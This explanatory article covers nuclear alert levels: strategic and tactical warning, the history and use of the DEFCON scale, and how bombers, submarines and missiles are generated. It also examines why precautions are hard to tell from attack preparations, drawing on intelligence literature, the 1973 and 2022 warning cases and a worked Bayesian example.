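# Raising nuclear alert levels: strategic warning, human judgment and automated analysis

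## What is a nuclear alert, and what kind of warning prompts one?

A nuclear alert is an order that makes nuclear forces more ready to fight. In peacetime the United States keeps only part of its nuclear force ready to launch at short notice, which planners call "day-to-day alert". An alert order brings more of the force to that level of readiness, for instance by loading bombers and sending submarines to sea. Planners call this process "force generation" and the resulting posture, with most usable weapons ready, a "generated alert". The order does not launch any weapons, and leaders can reverse it.

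In a crisis, raising the alert is usually the second of four decisions. Intelligence analysts first assess signs that an adversary may be preparing an attack. Leaders or senior commanders then decide whether to raise the readiness of their own forces. If satellites or radars later indicate missiles in flight, officers have to judge whether the alarm is real. If they believe it is, a head of state or government has to decide whether to order a strike. Real crises rarely reach the fourth decision, and most stop after the second. A false alarm can also reach a duty officer outside a crisis, when nobody has raised an alert.

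### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is intelligence, received before an attack begins, that one may be coming. Tactical warning is detection, by satellites or radar, that an enemy has already launched an attack. Judging each kind of warning requires different evidence. The terms do not refer to the size of the weapons, so radar detection of a thousand intercontinental missiles would still be tactical warning.

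Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, traces the terms "strategic warning" and "tactical warning" to the early Cold War. Intelligence agencies were responsible for strategic warning, which they hoped to give "while preparations for the attack are still in progress." Operational forces handled tactical warning, which could come at any time between a weapon's launch and its arrival. In 1979 the Director of Central Intelligence formalized this division in a directive that defined warning, as an intelligence task, to include strategic but not tactical warning. Proctor thinks this made sense when the overriding danger was a massive Soviet nuclear strike.

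Strategic warning is an inference that analysts draw from indicators, which are observable signs such as bombers dispersing to other airfields or an army cancelling leave. They keep a list of these indicators and judge from the pattern whether an attack is in preparation, a practice called indications and warning. They also have to persuade policymakers. Proctor cites Cynthia Grabo, an early and influential writer on the subject, who held that a warning did not exist until it had reached the policymaker and the policymaker recognized it as a warning. A warning that comes too late is useless, and leaders who are warned too early or too often learn to ignore the next warning.

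Tactical warning is closer to a measurement. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket, and operators have to separate that signal from sun glare, the aurora and other noise. They then work out whether the missile threatens anything they protect, and pass the result to command centers. For attacks on North America, the United States wants both infrared and radar sensors to agree. Even so, US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, accepts in its instructions that nobody can eliminate mistaken reports.

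Those instructions became public through a freedom-of-information request by the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. In the commentary *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, the institute's director quotes the command's definition of strategic warning as "a notification that enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent" (Hayes, 2026). The warning might arrive "minutes, hours, days, or longer before the start of hostilities" and would probably come from intelligence sources. The instructions date from September 2011 and may since have been replaced.

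Hayes, drawing on a reviewer, Herb Lin, finds the word "imminent" ambiguous. It could mean that missiles are already on their way, leaving minutes or tens of minutes. Or it could refer to a judgment, based mostly on non-technical signs, that a major attack will happen very soon, leaving at least hours or days. Hayes adds that nuclear strategists normally use "strategic warning" for a longer horizon, and that the command's instruction conflates the two ideas. The distinction matters because a president who hears that there is "strategic warning" needs to know whether there is time to convene the cabinet.

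Usage outside the nuclear field has drifted further. Proctor found that some recent writers use "strategic warning" to mean six months to two years' notice and "tactical warning" to mean days to weeks. By that convention, much of the intelligence that might prompt a nuclear alert would count as tactical. In older documents on nuclear forces, the terms nearly always have their Cold War meaning.

### How much time each kind allows

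An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast takes much less. Leaders never get the whole flight time to decide, because detecting the launch and convincing officers that it is real both take time. The radars that the United States deployed against Soviet missiles in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington that collects declassified records.

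Officials disagreed over what anyone could do in that time. In 1961 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess the warning, convene an emergency conference with the president, send an order and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. National Security Council staff had been more doubtful. They pointed out that commanders could call back bombers but not missiles, and questioned whether American doctrine would ever allow a launch based on a warning system alone.

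There can be even less time to respond. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false alarm that reached William Odom, an officer on President Carter's White House staff. The Pentagon's command center told him that sensors had detected a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. Odom later said he had wondered what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes."

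Strategic warning can give a country hours, days or weeks to prepare. Force generation takes hours or days, so only strategic warning leaves time to complete it. On tactical warning, a country can use the weapons it already has ready and perhaps get some bombers off the ground, but it cannot arm and disperse the rest. Strategic warning is uncertain, however. An adversary may be moving forces for an exercise, out of fear, or to make a point, and analysts may miss preparations for an attack altogether.

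Each kind of warning is also tied to a strike option. Launch on warning means firing a retaliatory strike on tactical warning, before the enemy's weapons explode. Paul Nitze, a veteran American official, thought this "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis because the alarm might be false. Pre-emption means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent, so it depends on strategic warning. The first integrated US nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included a pre-emptive option. But President Kennedy remarked that pre-emption was "not possible for us" after a briefing that put American losses from Soviet retaliation at 30 million.

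Raising an alert is a milder response to the same intelligence than using nuclear forces. It prepares the forces and, at least in theory, leaves the decision to use them for later.

### The DEFCON scale

The United States grades the readiness of its forces on a scale of defense readiness conditions, or DEFCONs, from 5 (normal) to 1 (maximum). The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, approved the scale on August 25, 1959, and put it into force on November 1. Until then, each major command had its own set of conditions. According to a declassified history of the period by NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, the reason for the change was that so many different directives could have caused great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency.

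NORAD's conditions of increased readiness counted upward, from Condition 1 to Condition 4, as forces became readier, while the new DEFCON scale counted downward. Under NORAD's interim conversion, its Conditions 1 and 2 corresponded to DEFCON 3, and its Conditions 3 and 4 to DEFCON 2. An officer used to one system who received a message written in the other could have mistaken a low state of readiness for a high one. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* traces the reform to communication mix-ups during a joint air defense exercise called Top Hand.

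The memorandum in which the Joint Chiefs set out the scale, quoted at length in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), describes the five levels roughly as follows:

- **DEFCON 5:** normal readiness, which forces can sustain indefinitely while they train and re-equip.
- **DEFCON 4:** a closer intelligence watch, with continuing analysis of the political and military situation in the area of tension.
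- **DEFCON 3:** certain portions of the force go above normal readiness.
- **DEFCON 2:** a further increase, short of the maximum, possibly with some military deployments and selected civil measures.
- **DEFCON 1:** the highest state of preparedness to carry out war plans.

The Joint Chiefs' wording describes DEFCON levels in terms of what forces should be ready to do, though popular accounts often treat them as a gauge of how close the world is to nuclear war. Danger can rise without anyone changing the level, and a commander can change the level over a crisis that has little to do with nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* lists two separate emergency conditions for an attack that is under way, and when either is in force all other forces go to DEFCON 1. The numbered scale is therefore used mostly before an attack, during the period of strategic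 warning.

US commands can be at different DEFCONs at the same time. For much of the Cold War, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, was routinely at DEFCON 4. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, it went to DEFCON 2 while most other commands were at DEFCON 3. Commands can also end an alert at different times. In 1973, SAC returned to normal on October 26, a day after the Federation says the alert began, but the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean did not do so until November 17. Some alerts cover only one region. Smithsonian magazine counts at least a dozen limited alerts since 1959, including one for US forces in Korea in August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers.

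Worldwide alerts are much rarer. Only four are publicly known, and none took all US forces beyond DEFCON 3.

| Year | Level | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | DEFCON 3 | Collapse of the Paris summit after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane |
| 1962 | DEFCON 3 (SAC at DEFCON 2) | Discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba |
| 1973 | DEFCON 3 | Soviet message that Moscow might intervene in the Arab-Israeli war |
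| 2001 | DEFCON 3 | Terrorist attacks of September 11 |

No report of missiles in flight set off any of the four alerts, and not all of them were responses to strategic warning of a nuclear attack. Burr and Kimball (2022) recount in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that after Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, walked out of the summit in 1960, officials worried that the Soviets might move against the United States or its European allies. The defense secretary, Thomas Gates, went from DEFCON 4 to 3 as a "prudent" step. He was reacting to worsening relations, and their account mentions no sign that Soviet forces were preparing to strike. Governments also use alerts to send messages. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes American leaders of the 1950s and early 1960s as turning to displays of readiness almost by reflex, ostensibly to deter adversaries or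 support diplomacy.

The 2001 alert fits the pattern of a nuclear alert least well. The attackers used hijacked airliners, and the attack was already under way when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered the armed forces to Defense Condition 3 (DEFCON 3), which the 9/11 Commission's *911 Report* describes simply as an increased state of military readiness. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, told Smithsonian magazine that the authorities seized on DEFCON 3 as the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases, although the military knew it suited the situation poorly. A DEFCON order triggers prepared plans, which that day included closing the blast doors of NORAD's mountain command center and putting bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert. The level returned to DEFCON 4 on September 14.

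One well-known nuclear alert is missing from the table because it did not change the DEFCON level. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly had the Pentagon raise the readiness of nuclear and other forces in ways that the Soviet Union would notice. The orders, which survive in the Department of Defense's *Test of U. S. Military Readiness* (1969), directed several commands to reach the highest readiness they could "consistent with no change in DEFCON." The instructions to the Pacific commander ended with an explicit order not to change the DEFCON.

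## What changes when nuclear forces leave their day-to-day posture?

Force generation is mostly physical work, and the amount varies widely by type of weapon. An unarmed bomber needs a lot of preparation, whereas a modern missile in a silo is nearly always ready to fire.

### Bombers

To generate a bomber, a base recalls the crew, finishes or abandons any maintenance, fuels the aircraft, loads its weapons and gives the crew its routes and targets. The bomber then either waits near the runway with its crew close by (ground alert) or flies fully armed in rotation with other bombers (airborne alert).

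Strategic Air Command (SAC) began continuous ground alert in October 1957 because its planners feared a surprise Soviet attack would destroy the bombers on the ground. The planners wanted a third of the aircraft armed and able to take off within 15 minutes. The share on alert was 11 percent in the first year, according to SAC's official history of its alert operations (Strategic Air Command, 1991). It reached a third in 1960 and, on President Kennedy's orders, half in July 1961.

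Commanders can also disperse bombers to more airfields, which gives an attacker more targets and shortens the queue for each runway. SAC dispersed its B-47s in the Cuban crisis and in 1968 planned a similar dispersal of its B-52s and tankers that included civilian airports. The US Air Force has practiced a version of this since 2019, with bombers flying between small airfields as far away as Canada. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that dispersal works less well against an enemy with enough long-range weapons to hit many airfields at once.

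A checklist from September 1964 shows how SAC tied these steps to the DEFCON scale. It belonged to a reconnaissance wing in Kansas that also operated a squadron of Atlas missiles. The table starts at DEFCON 3, one step above SAC's usual DEFCON 4, and follows the account in the National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019).

| Level | Bombers | Land-based missiles |
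|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 3 | Battle staffs assemble and prepare to disperse aircraft; flights stay within four hours of base | Technicians work around the clock to ready missiles that are not on alert |
| DEFCON 2 | Bases generate the whole force immediately; staff return from leave, first-wave crews stay on base and study their missions, and most other flying stops | SAC takes control of test missiles that can carry warheads; only launch crews may remain at control sites |
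| DEFCON 1 | Crews start their engines, receive the order, shut down and stay in the aircraft | Crews sit at their consoles and launch generators come on; at a further stage, DEFCON 1M, they count down to the last point at which they can hold |

Bomber posture changed most between DEFCON 3 and DEFCON 2. Under these rules, an alert that stopped at DEFCON 3 changed little for most of the aircraft not already on ground alert.

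A bomber could take off without being committed to an attack. Under a procedure called positive control, its crew flew to a set point and circled there until they received a separate order to go on to their target. This let SAC launch bombers early to save them from destruction and still be able to call them back.

A shortage of people rather than aircraft sometimes limits generation. On November 12, 1969, with many of its crews committed to the war in Southeast Asia, SAC would have lacked crews for 66 of the bombers it planned to generate, or 13 percent of them.

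Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) plans for DEFCON 3 required generals to staff its airborne command posts, but during the 1973 alert it did not have enough generals to fill every crisis job, according to its history for fiscal year 1974 (Strategic Air Command, 1974). Some stayed at their usual posts on telephone alert. SAC's head of operations concluded that the lack of generals at Ellsworth, a base in South Dakota, would have hampered a positive-control launch if anyone had ordered one. That December, SAC cut the requirement to six named posts.

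### Submarines and land-based missiles

A missile submarine is ready when it is at sea, in range of its targets and in contact with its commanders. To ready one that is in port, the navy has to finish or cut short repairs, get the crew and supplies aboard, and sail it to a patrol area. The United States has 14 such submarines, and eight to ten are usually at sea. Kristensen and colleagues believe that four or five of them are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, and that the navy could bring another four or five to full alert in hours or days. Each submarine carries about 90 warheads on average, so a single departure adds substantially to the force at sea.

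Silo missiles need the least work when alert levels rise. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put the launch process at about two minutes for American land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. The first generation of land-based missiles ran on liquid fuel and needed more work. During the Cuban crisis, the number of operational intercontinental missiles rose from 132 to 182, then fell to 150, depending on maintenance and the supply of liquid oxygen. Nine of the 182 came from test and training facilities at Vandenberg in California. The Minuteman and Titan II missiles that followed had a combined alert rate of over 90 percent.

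The United States can still add warheads to its silo missiles. Its 400 deployed Minuteman III missiles carry one each, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the force has enough warheads assigned to it to double that. Another 50 silos are empty but ready to receive missiles from storage. Loading them would take longer than an ordinary alert and would be a step for a long period of tension.

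Mobile missiles, which Russia, China and several other countries carry on trucks, depend on being hard to find. Launchers in garrison are at known locations, so generation means driving them out to field positions, along with the vehicles used to guard, supply and command them. A mobile missile may be technically able to fire from its garrison, but it gets most of its protection only after it leaves.

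### Weapons in storage

Some countries store most of their warheads apart from the missiles or aircraft that would carry them. Before such a weapon is ready, guards have to move the warhead from its depot and technicians have to attach it. The launcher may then have to move too. Separate storage makes unauthorized use harder, but it also creates more work in a crisis and more movements for an adversary to notice.

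The nuclear weapons at American bomber bases are an intermediate case, stored close to the aircraft but not loaded on them. One of the three nuclear bomber bases, Barksdale in Louisiana, does not yet have its own nuclear storage, so its B-52s would have to collect weapons elsewhere or wait for a delivery.

Storage also matters for "dual-capable" missiles, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), five countries field them: China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. A unit with these missiles can be fully ready for conventional war while its nuclear warheads are still in a depot.

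### Force Generation Levels

SAC added newly armed aircraft to the alert before its whole force was ready. Its war plan divided the bombers and tankers into three groups. The Alfa force was on alert every day. The Charlie force joined it next as generation proceeded. The Foxtrot force, made up of the remaining aircraft with assigned war missions, went on alert last and could serve as a reserve. In 1974 a wing of 15 B-52s of the later G or H models contributed five sorties to the Charlie force.

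SAC controlled this expansion through "Force Generation Levels". An aircraft counted as generated once ground crews had configured it for its war mission. Under the rules described in the 1974 history, each generated bomber or tanker joined the alert as soon as it was ready, even if that was earlier than planned, and the alert force at any level was the largest that could be launched under the warning received so far. Longer warning allowed more preparation, which made more forces available for the war plan.

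The value of strategic warning therefore increased gradually with the time it gave SAC to prepare. If an attack came halfway through generation, SAC would have had the Alfa force and however many Charlie and Foxtrot aircraft its ground crews had finished. A late alert order would have left fewer weapons ready, but it would still have been useful. For anyone deciding whether to act on ambiguous intelligence, waiting for better evidence means having fewer weapons ready if an attack comes, and how many fewer depends on how fast the force can generate.

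### How much of the 1962 force depended on warning?

Figures from 1962 give a rough idea of how many more weapons the United States could use after raising its alert level. A draft memorandum from McNamara to Kennedy put the alert force, which the United States could hope to use with tactical warning alone, at 1,512 weapons as of June 30, with a combined yield of 2,710 megatons. Norris (2012) estimated in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a reconstruction of both sides' arsenals, that a large American attack that October would have used over 3,500 "fully generated" weapons.

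The difference, about 2,000 weapons or 57 percent of the generated force, depended on somebody acting on strategic warning.

The 3,500 figure is Norris's own estimate. SAC peaked at 2,962 weapons on November 4. Norris added 112 warheads on seven submarines under Atlantic Command, about 200 weapons in the Pacific and about 250 in Europe, some of them on aircraft carriers, for a total of 3,524. He also estimated the generated force's yield at about 6,300 megatons, but this is less certain because he assumed that the additional weapons had the same average yield as those in McNamara's table.

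The subtraction is also imperfect because the two totals have different dates. New missiles were entering service throughout 1962, so some of the 2,000 reflects growth in the arsenal between June and November. But SAC had about half of its bombers on ground alert at the time, so one would expect a gap of roughly this size.

SAC's readiness peaked on November 4, 13 days after Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles on television and a week after Khrushchev agreed to remove them. Much of the increase probably came in the first few days, but SAC took almost two weeks to get its last aircraft and missiles ready.

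### Who is ready in 2026?

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed countries had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. About 4,012 were deployed, meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert on ballistic missiles. So the great majority of usable warheads, including about half of the deployed ones, would need some preparation before anyone could fire them.

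The United States has about 1,670 deployed strategic warheads: 400 on silo missiles, roughly 970 on submarines and 300 at bomber bases. The silo missiles are ready day to day. If four or five submarines are on hard alert with 90 warheads each, they add between 360 and 450, for a total of roughly 760 to 850 ready warheads. That is about half of the strategic total, compared with 43 percent in the 1962 calculation. The rest are on submarines that are in port or not yet in position, or in storage at bomber bases. Another 100 or so tactical bombs are at air bases in Europe.

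The generated total could now grow because the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. The command that runs US bombers and silo missiles has since said it is ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on its missiles and restore the nuclear role of 30 B-52s that can currently carry only conventional weapons, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Restoring those bombers would add to the generated total but would not by itself make more weapons ready day to day, so the United States would gain more from strategic warning than it does now.

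**Russia** also has around 1,770 deployed warheads, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates cited in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). It has silo missiles, mobile missiles and submarines, and together with the United States it accounts for nearly all the warheads on high alert. Subtracting the American figure from SIPRI's world total leaves roughly 1,250 to 1,440 warheads on high alert, most of them Russian, assuming SIPRI counts submarines on alert in the same way. Kristensen and Korda put Russia's total stockpile at perhaps 4,400, so some 2,600 warheads are not deployed. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a nuclear storage site in Belarus appears to be almost finished, so Russia may be preparing to store some weapons closer to NATO.

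**Britain and France** have much smaller forces on high alert. Britain has at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, and its peacetime nuclear force is entirely sea-based. France has about 290 warheads, for submarines and Rafale fighters. SIPRI's high-alert figure covers only ballistic missiles, so it excludes the Rafales' weapons.

**China** has traditionally had the least ready forces of the five, though this may be changing. Kristensen and Korda think that perhaps up to 34 of its roughly 620 warheads were deployed in January 2026 and that the vast majority were in storage. The evidence for these deployments is indirect. The Pentagon has suggested that a few mobile missile battalions may receive warheads during peacetime exercises, and American officials have privately told Kristensen and Korda that a submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry warheads. By the Pentagon's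 count, China has also loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, but nobody has confirmed that any of them have nuclear warheads.

Counting launchers would give a misleading picture of Chinese readiness. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of 4,000 kilometers that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, but only 100 nuclear warheads for them. India may have begun to put a few warheads on a submarine for occasional patrols.

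### Should American bombers go back on alert?

American bombers have been off day-to-day alert since September 28, 1991, the day after President George H. W. Bush ordered them to stand down. In October 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan panel created by Congress, recommended that the Air Force prepare for some of the future bomber fleet to be on continuous alert by the time the new B-21 bomber is fully operational.

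The case for keeping bombers armed is that unarmed bombers are vulnerable while crews load their weapons and prepare them for flight. The Obama administration used the same reasoning in 2010 when it decided against lowering the readiness of its missiles. According to Brown and Lewis, the administration concluded in its review that an adversary might have an incentive to attack before the United States had finished "re-alerting". Brown and Lewis thought the bigger problem was the expectation of a prompt response, and wanted the president to plan for retaliation that might come days after an attack.

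Continuous alert also requires many crews. When SAC raised its ground alert to half the force in 1961, it set a ratio of 1.8 crews for every aircraft. Today about 60 bombers are assigned to nuclear missions, and fewer are operational on any given day, so even a modest alert would tie up a sizable part of the force.

The recommendation has had little effect so far. Kristensen and colleagues reported in early 2026 that US bombers still carry no nuclear weapons in normal circumstances, and the B-21 has yet to enter service. Instead, the Air Force practices generating its existing bombers. B-52 crews at Minot in North Dakota do this every April in an exercise called Prairie Vigilance, which normally leads up to Global Thunder, a week-long exercise of US nuclear forces later in the year.

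## Why is it hard to tell preparation for attack from precaution?

A government that loads bombers, recalls crews and drives missiles out of garrison may be planning an attack, or it may fear that someone else is. Both cases involve many of the same steps, and outsiders see only some of them.

### Lists, baselines and judgment

American intelligence agencies began drawing up lists of warning signs in about 1948, with the Soviet Union in mind. Cynthia Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, a handbook she first wrote as a classified text in the early 1970s, describes how analysts compile and use them. She distinguishes an indicator (a step an adversary might take before a war) from an indication (evidence that the step is happening). "Mobilization" is too vague to watch for, so a list may break it into a dozen or more specific actions. The compilers draw on history and logic (any attacker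 has to supply its troops and give an order), on the adversary's military doctrine, and on its actions in its last real crisis. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 led American analysts to revise a number of items. The KGB later drew up its own list of warning signs for a Western nuclear attack.

A list is of little use without a baseline, meaning a record of what the adversary's forces do in normal times, such as how many submarines are usually in port or how often a missile unit trains. Grabo thought that agencies knew their baselines less well than they believed. They regularly reported that a country's forces were in their normal state, and they were usually right, but only because things are normal about 95 percent of the time. They would usually have been right even with no information. Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), repeats a story about a British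 Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war that reached him, and reputedly said he had been wrong only twice.

Military activity either above or below the baseline can be a warning sign. Indicator lists therefore include both unusually heavy training and a near-halt to training, which puzzles people new to them. Heavy training may prepare troops for an operation weeks or months away. When a real alert comes, commanders cancel routine exercises and call units back to base, so a report that "things look pretty quiet" can describe an army getting ready to fight.

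Analysts then have to judge what the departures mean. Grabo's favorite tool was a chronology arranged by when events happened rather than when reports arrived. She wanted it to include significant moves by the analysts' own side, because these might explain what the adversary was doing. She wrote that ticking off actions on a list had never produced a warning and never would. Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and collectors detect only some of those.

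### Why precautions look like preparations

Grabo judges conventional forces mainly by scale. If a country masses far more ground troops than it needs to defend an area, it is probably preparing to attack. Air defense and civil defense measures are harder to interpret alone, because a government takes them if it fears an attack, but also if it plans to attack and expects retaliation. Grabo would look at whether the country's offensive forces were growing at the same time.

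Having more tanks than defense requires can suggest preparation for attack, but this test works much less well for nuclear forces, because the weapons a country needs for retaliation are largely the ones it would use to strike first. Dispersing bombers or mobile missiles makes them both harder to destroy and quicker to use.

A nuclear alert is itself one of the warning signs the other side watches for. Grabo considered full combat readiness one of the most serious signs, since governments would order it only if they expected a war. But a government may expect a war because it thinks its opponent will start one. If the opponent responds to the alert by raising its own readiness, the first government will feel that its fears were justified. Some leaders avoid precautions for this reason. Betts recounts in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that Stalin had abundant warning of the German attack of June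 1941 but held back from defensive measures he thought might provoke it.

Some signs distinguish preparation for attack from precaution better than others. Grabo's examples include laying mines in sea approaches, sending interpreters and prisoner interrogators to front-line units, and releasing nuclear weapons from tight central control to commanders. She thought none of these would ever be necessary for defense. That seems right for the interrogators but doubtful for the nuclear weapons, because a country that keeps its warheads in depots has to move them to their launchers before it can retaliate.

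Exercises add to the confusion because they imitate war and have long been a cover story for troop movements. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union announced a series of exercises in and around Czechoslovakia and published a scenario for one of them. According to Grabo, the troops held no real exercises all summer and were instead mobilizing for the invasion. Much American intelligence reporting nevertheless repeated the Soviet descriptions, as did some studies written after the invasion. The Soviet Union and its allies said they feared that NATO would also use exercises to hide preparations for an attack, and this fear mattered in the war scare of 1983.

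Deception can work without hiding everything. Grabo cites a study by Barton Whaley of attacks that achieved surprise, in which the victims were wrong about the place in 72 percent of cases, the time in 66 percent and the attacker's strength in 57 percent. Sometimes secrecy is enough without deception. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and whole missile units to Cuba, and no rumor of their departure reached the West. American intelligence noticed only what was on ships or already on the island.

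According to the CIA's *Strategic Warning*, an attacker can almost never fully conceal large deployments but has a good chance of concealing the last moves before an assault. Early evidence is therefore mostly ambiguous, and evidence that would distinguish preparation for attack from precaution may come too late to use.

### Israel in 1973 and Ukraine in 2022

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Israel had counted on at least 48 hours' clear notice, enough to call up its reserves. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, traces the warning failure partly to a belief that Israeli intelligence officers called "the Concept". They believed Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from hitting back deep inside Egypt. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, therefore watched Egypt's airfields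 and judged that its air force would not be ready before winter. But Egypt had dropped the idea of opening with a bombing campaign and planned to send ground troops across the Suez Canal instead.

From the late 1960s, Egypt held a yearly exercise near the Suez Canal that simulated an invasion, so Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops. About a week before the 1973 war, Egypt mobilized four divisions of reservists, supposedly for that year's exercise, and then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel's senior commanders grasped what was happening only on October 5, when more infantry and munitions were already moving toward the canal. They ordered a partial call-up the next morning, the day of the attack.

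A false alarm had made matters worse. In a footnote, Betts reports that the Israeli command had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, turned out to be wrong in May, and in the autumn he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Betts's source is a private communication from one scholar, Michael Handel, which is thin evidence for how much the episode mattered. But it is plausible that an apparent false alarm would weaken later warnings. This could happen even if the first warning was correct, because an attacker might call off an operation after the victim noticed it.

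Missing one attack can lead officials to fear another on weaker evidence. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, American officials who had not expected it worried for a long time that Romania would be next, though Grabo recalls almost no evidence of Soviet troops massing on the Romanian border.

The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine were much more successful. American and British intelligence services alerted their governments three months ahead, according to Copple. Russia then moved large forces toward the border from its central and western military districts, and by February 19, 2022, days before the invasion, it was setting up field hospitals. Grabo had advised analysts not to overlook such small logistic details, because they help show that a build-up is more than an exercise or an idle threat.

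France and Germany were still caught off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. This shows why Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues for placing warnings on a spectrum between full success and complete failure. The governments that predicted the invasion also got other things wrong. The United States was surprised by how well Ukraine resisted, as the Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* points out, and so was Russia.

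The success in Ukraine is only limited evidence about nuclear warning. An army needs months to assemble an invasion force of that size and has to do it largely in the open. Grabo acknowledged that a nuclear-armed state could in theory prepare a devastating strike with almost no visible activity. She added that few analysts still expected such an attack without a prior breakdown in relations or some other military or political sign. That is somewhat reassuring, but a breakdown in relations would also lead a frightened government to put its forces on alert as a precaution.

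### How much should a sign change the estimate?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the problem more precise. The probability of an attack, given a sign, is:

P(attack | sign) = P(sign | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(sign)

To use invented numbers, suppose that 1 percent of crises involve preparations for attack, and that a certain sign, such as the dispersal of bombers, appears in 90 percent of those crises and 10 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 crises, 100 would involve preparations for attack, and the sign would appear in 90 of them. It would also appear in 990 of the other 9,900. So of the 1,080 crises with the sign, 90, or about 8 percent, would involve preparations for attack.

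Other crises produce most sightings of the sign because they far outnumber real preparations, even though the sign is nine times as common in real preparations.

| What analysts have seen | Real preparations | Other crises | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One sign | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Two independent signs | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Two signs with a common cause | 90 | 660 | 12% |

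A second sign with the same error rates would raise the probability to 45 percent, but only if it were independent of the first, which real indicators seldom are. A single alert order may disperse the bombers, recall the crews and fill the radio networks with traffic, whether the government that gave it is aggressive or afraid. An analyst who has seen the bombers disperse should already expect the crews to return. If the second sign follows the first in all cases where an attack is being prepared and in two-thirds of the others, as in the last row of the table, the probability rises only to 12 percent. Signs can also be correlated because two agencies unknowingly rely on the same source, or because an adversary has planted several as part of one deception.

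A single sign that governments rarely show when they only fear an attack would be stronger evidence of attack preparations than a long list of common signs. If it appeared in 90 percent of real preparations but only 1 percent of other crises, it alone would raise the probability that a government was preparing to attack from 1 percent to 48 percent.

On these figures, a government that raised its alert level at the first sign would do so 1,080 times to catch 90 of the 100 real attacks, with 11 false alarms for each attack caught. If it waited for two independent signs, it would raise the alert only 180 times, but it would miss 19 attacks and have less time to generate its forces for the rest. Grabo pointed out that policymakers care about the consequences of an event as well as its odds. Even after only one sign, the 8 percent chance of nuclear attack would be terrifying.

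The starting estimate of 1 percent is the weakest number. No nuclear-armed state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another, so nobody can calculate how often such crises end in one. History gives only rough guidance even for conventional war. The Israeli research institute INSS counts about a dozen twentieth-century wars that opened with a surprise attack and finds that the victim was unprepared each time, but a list of wars leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. The starting estimate also strongly affects the conclusion. An analyst who began at 10 percent instead of 1 percent would reach 50 percent after the first sign, and could disagree completely with a colleague who had seen the same evidence.

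Researchers have applied the rule to past crises. In one study Grabo describes, the odds of a major Chinese intervention in the Korean War reached three to one in favor by mid-November 1950. In another, the odds that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba went from more than three to one against in mid-September 1962 to even in the first week of October, about a week before the missiles were discovered. She suspected that such exercises make the method look better than it is, because nobody can recreate the pressure of the time or all the false reports that analysts had to consider. She also doubted that it would protect against deception, which can require an analyst to discard a whole body of apparently reliable evidence. She thought its main benefit was making people examine each item and say what they thought it meant.

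### Satellites and shared sensors

Satellites make it easier to keep a record of normal activity and to notice when something has moved. Private companies now sell images too, and in the winter of 2021–22 news organizations published commercial pictures of Russian troops and equipment near Ukraine. Governments can use such pictures to support a warning without exposing secret sources, and outsiders can check them. But a picture of a missile launcher in a forest does not show what orders its crew has.

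More frequent pictures also show more anomalies, most of them harmless. Grabo's rule was that "while not all anomalies lead to crises, all crises are made up of anomalies." Analysts, and any AI tools that help them, therefore have more to explain when collection improves.

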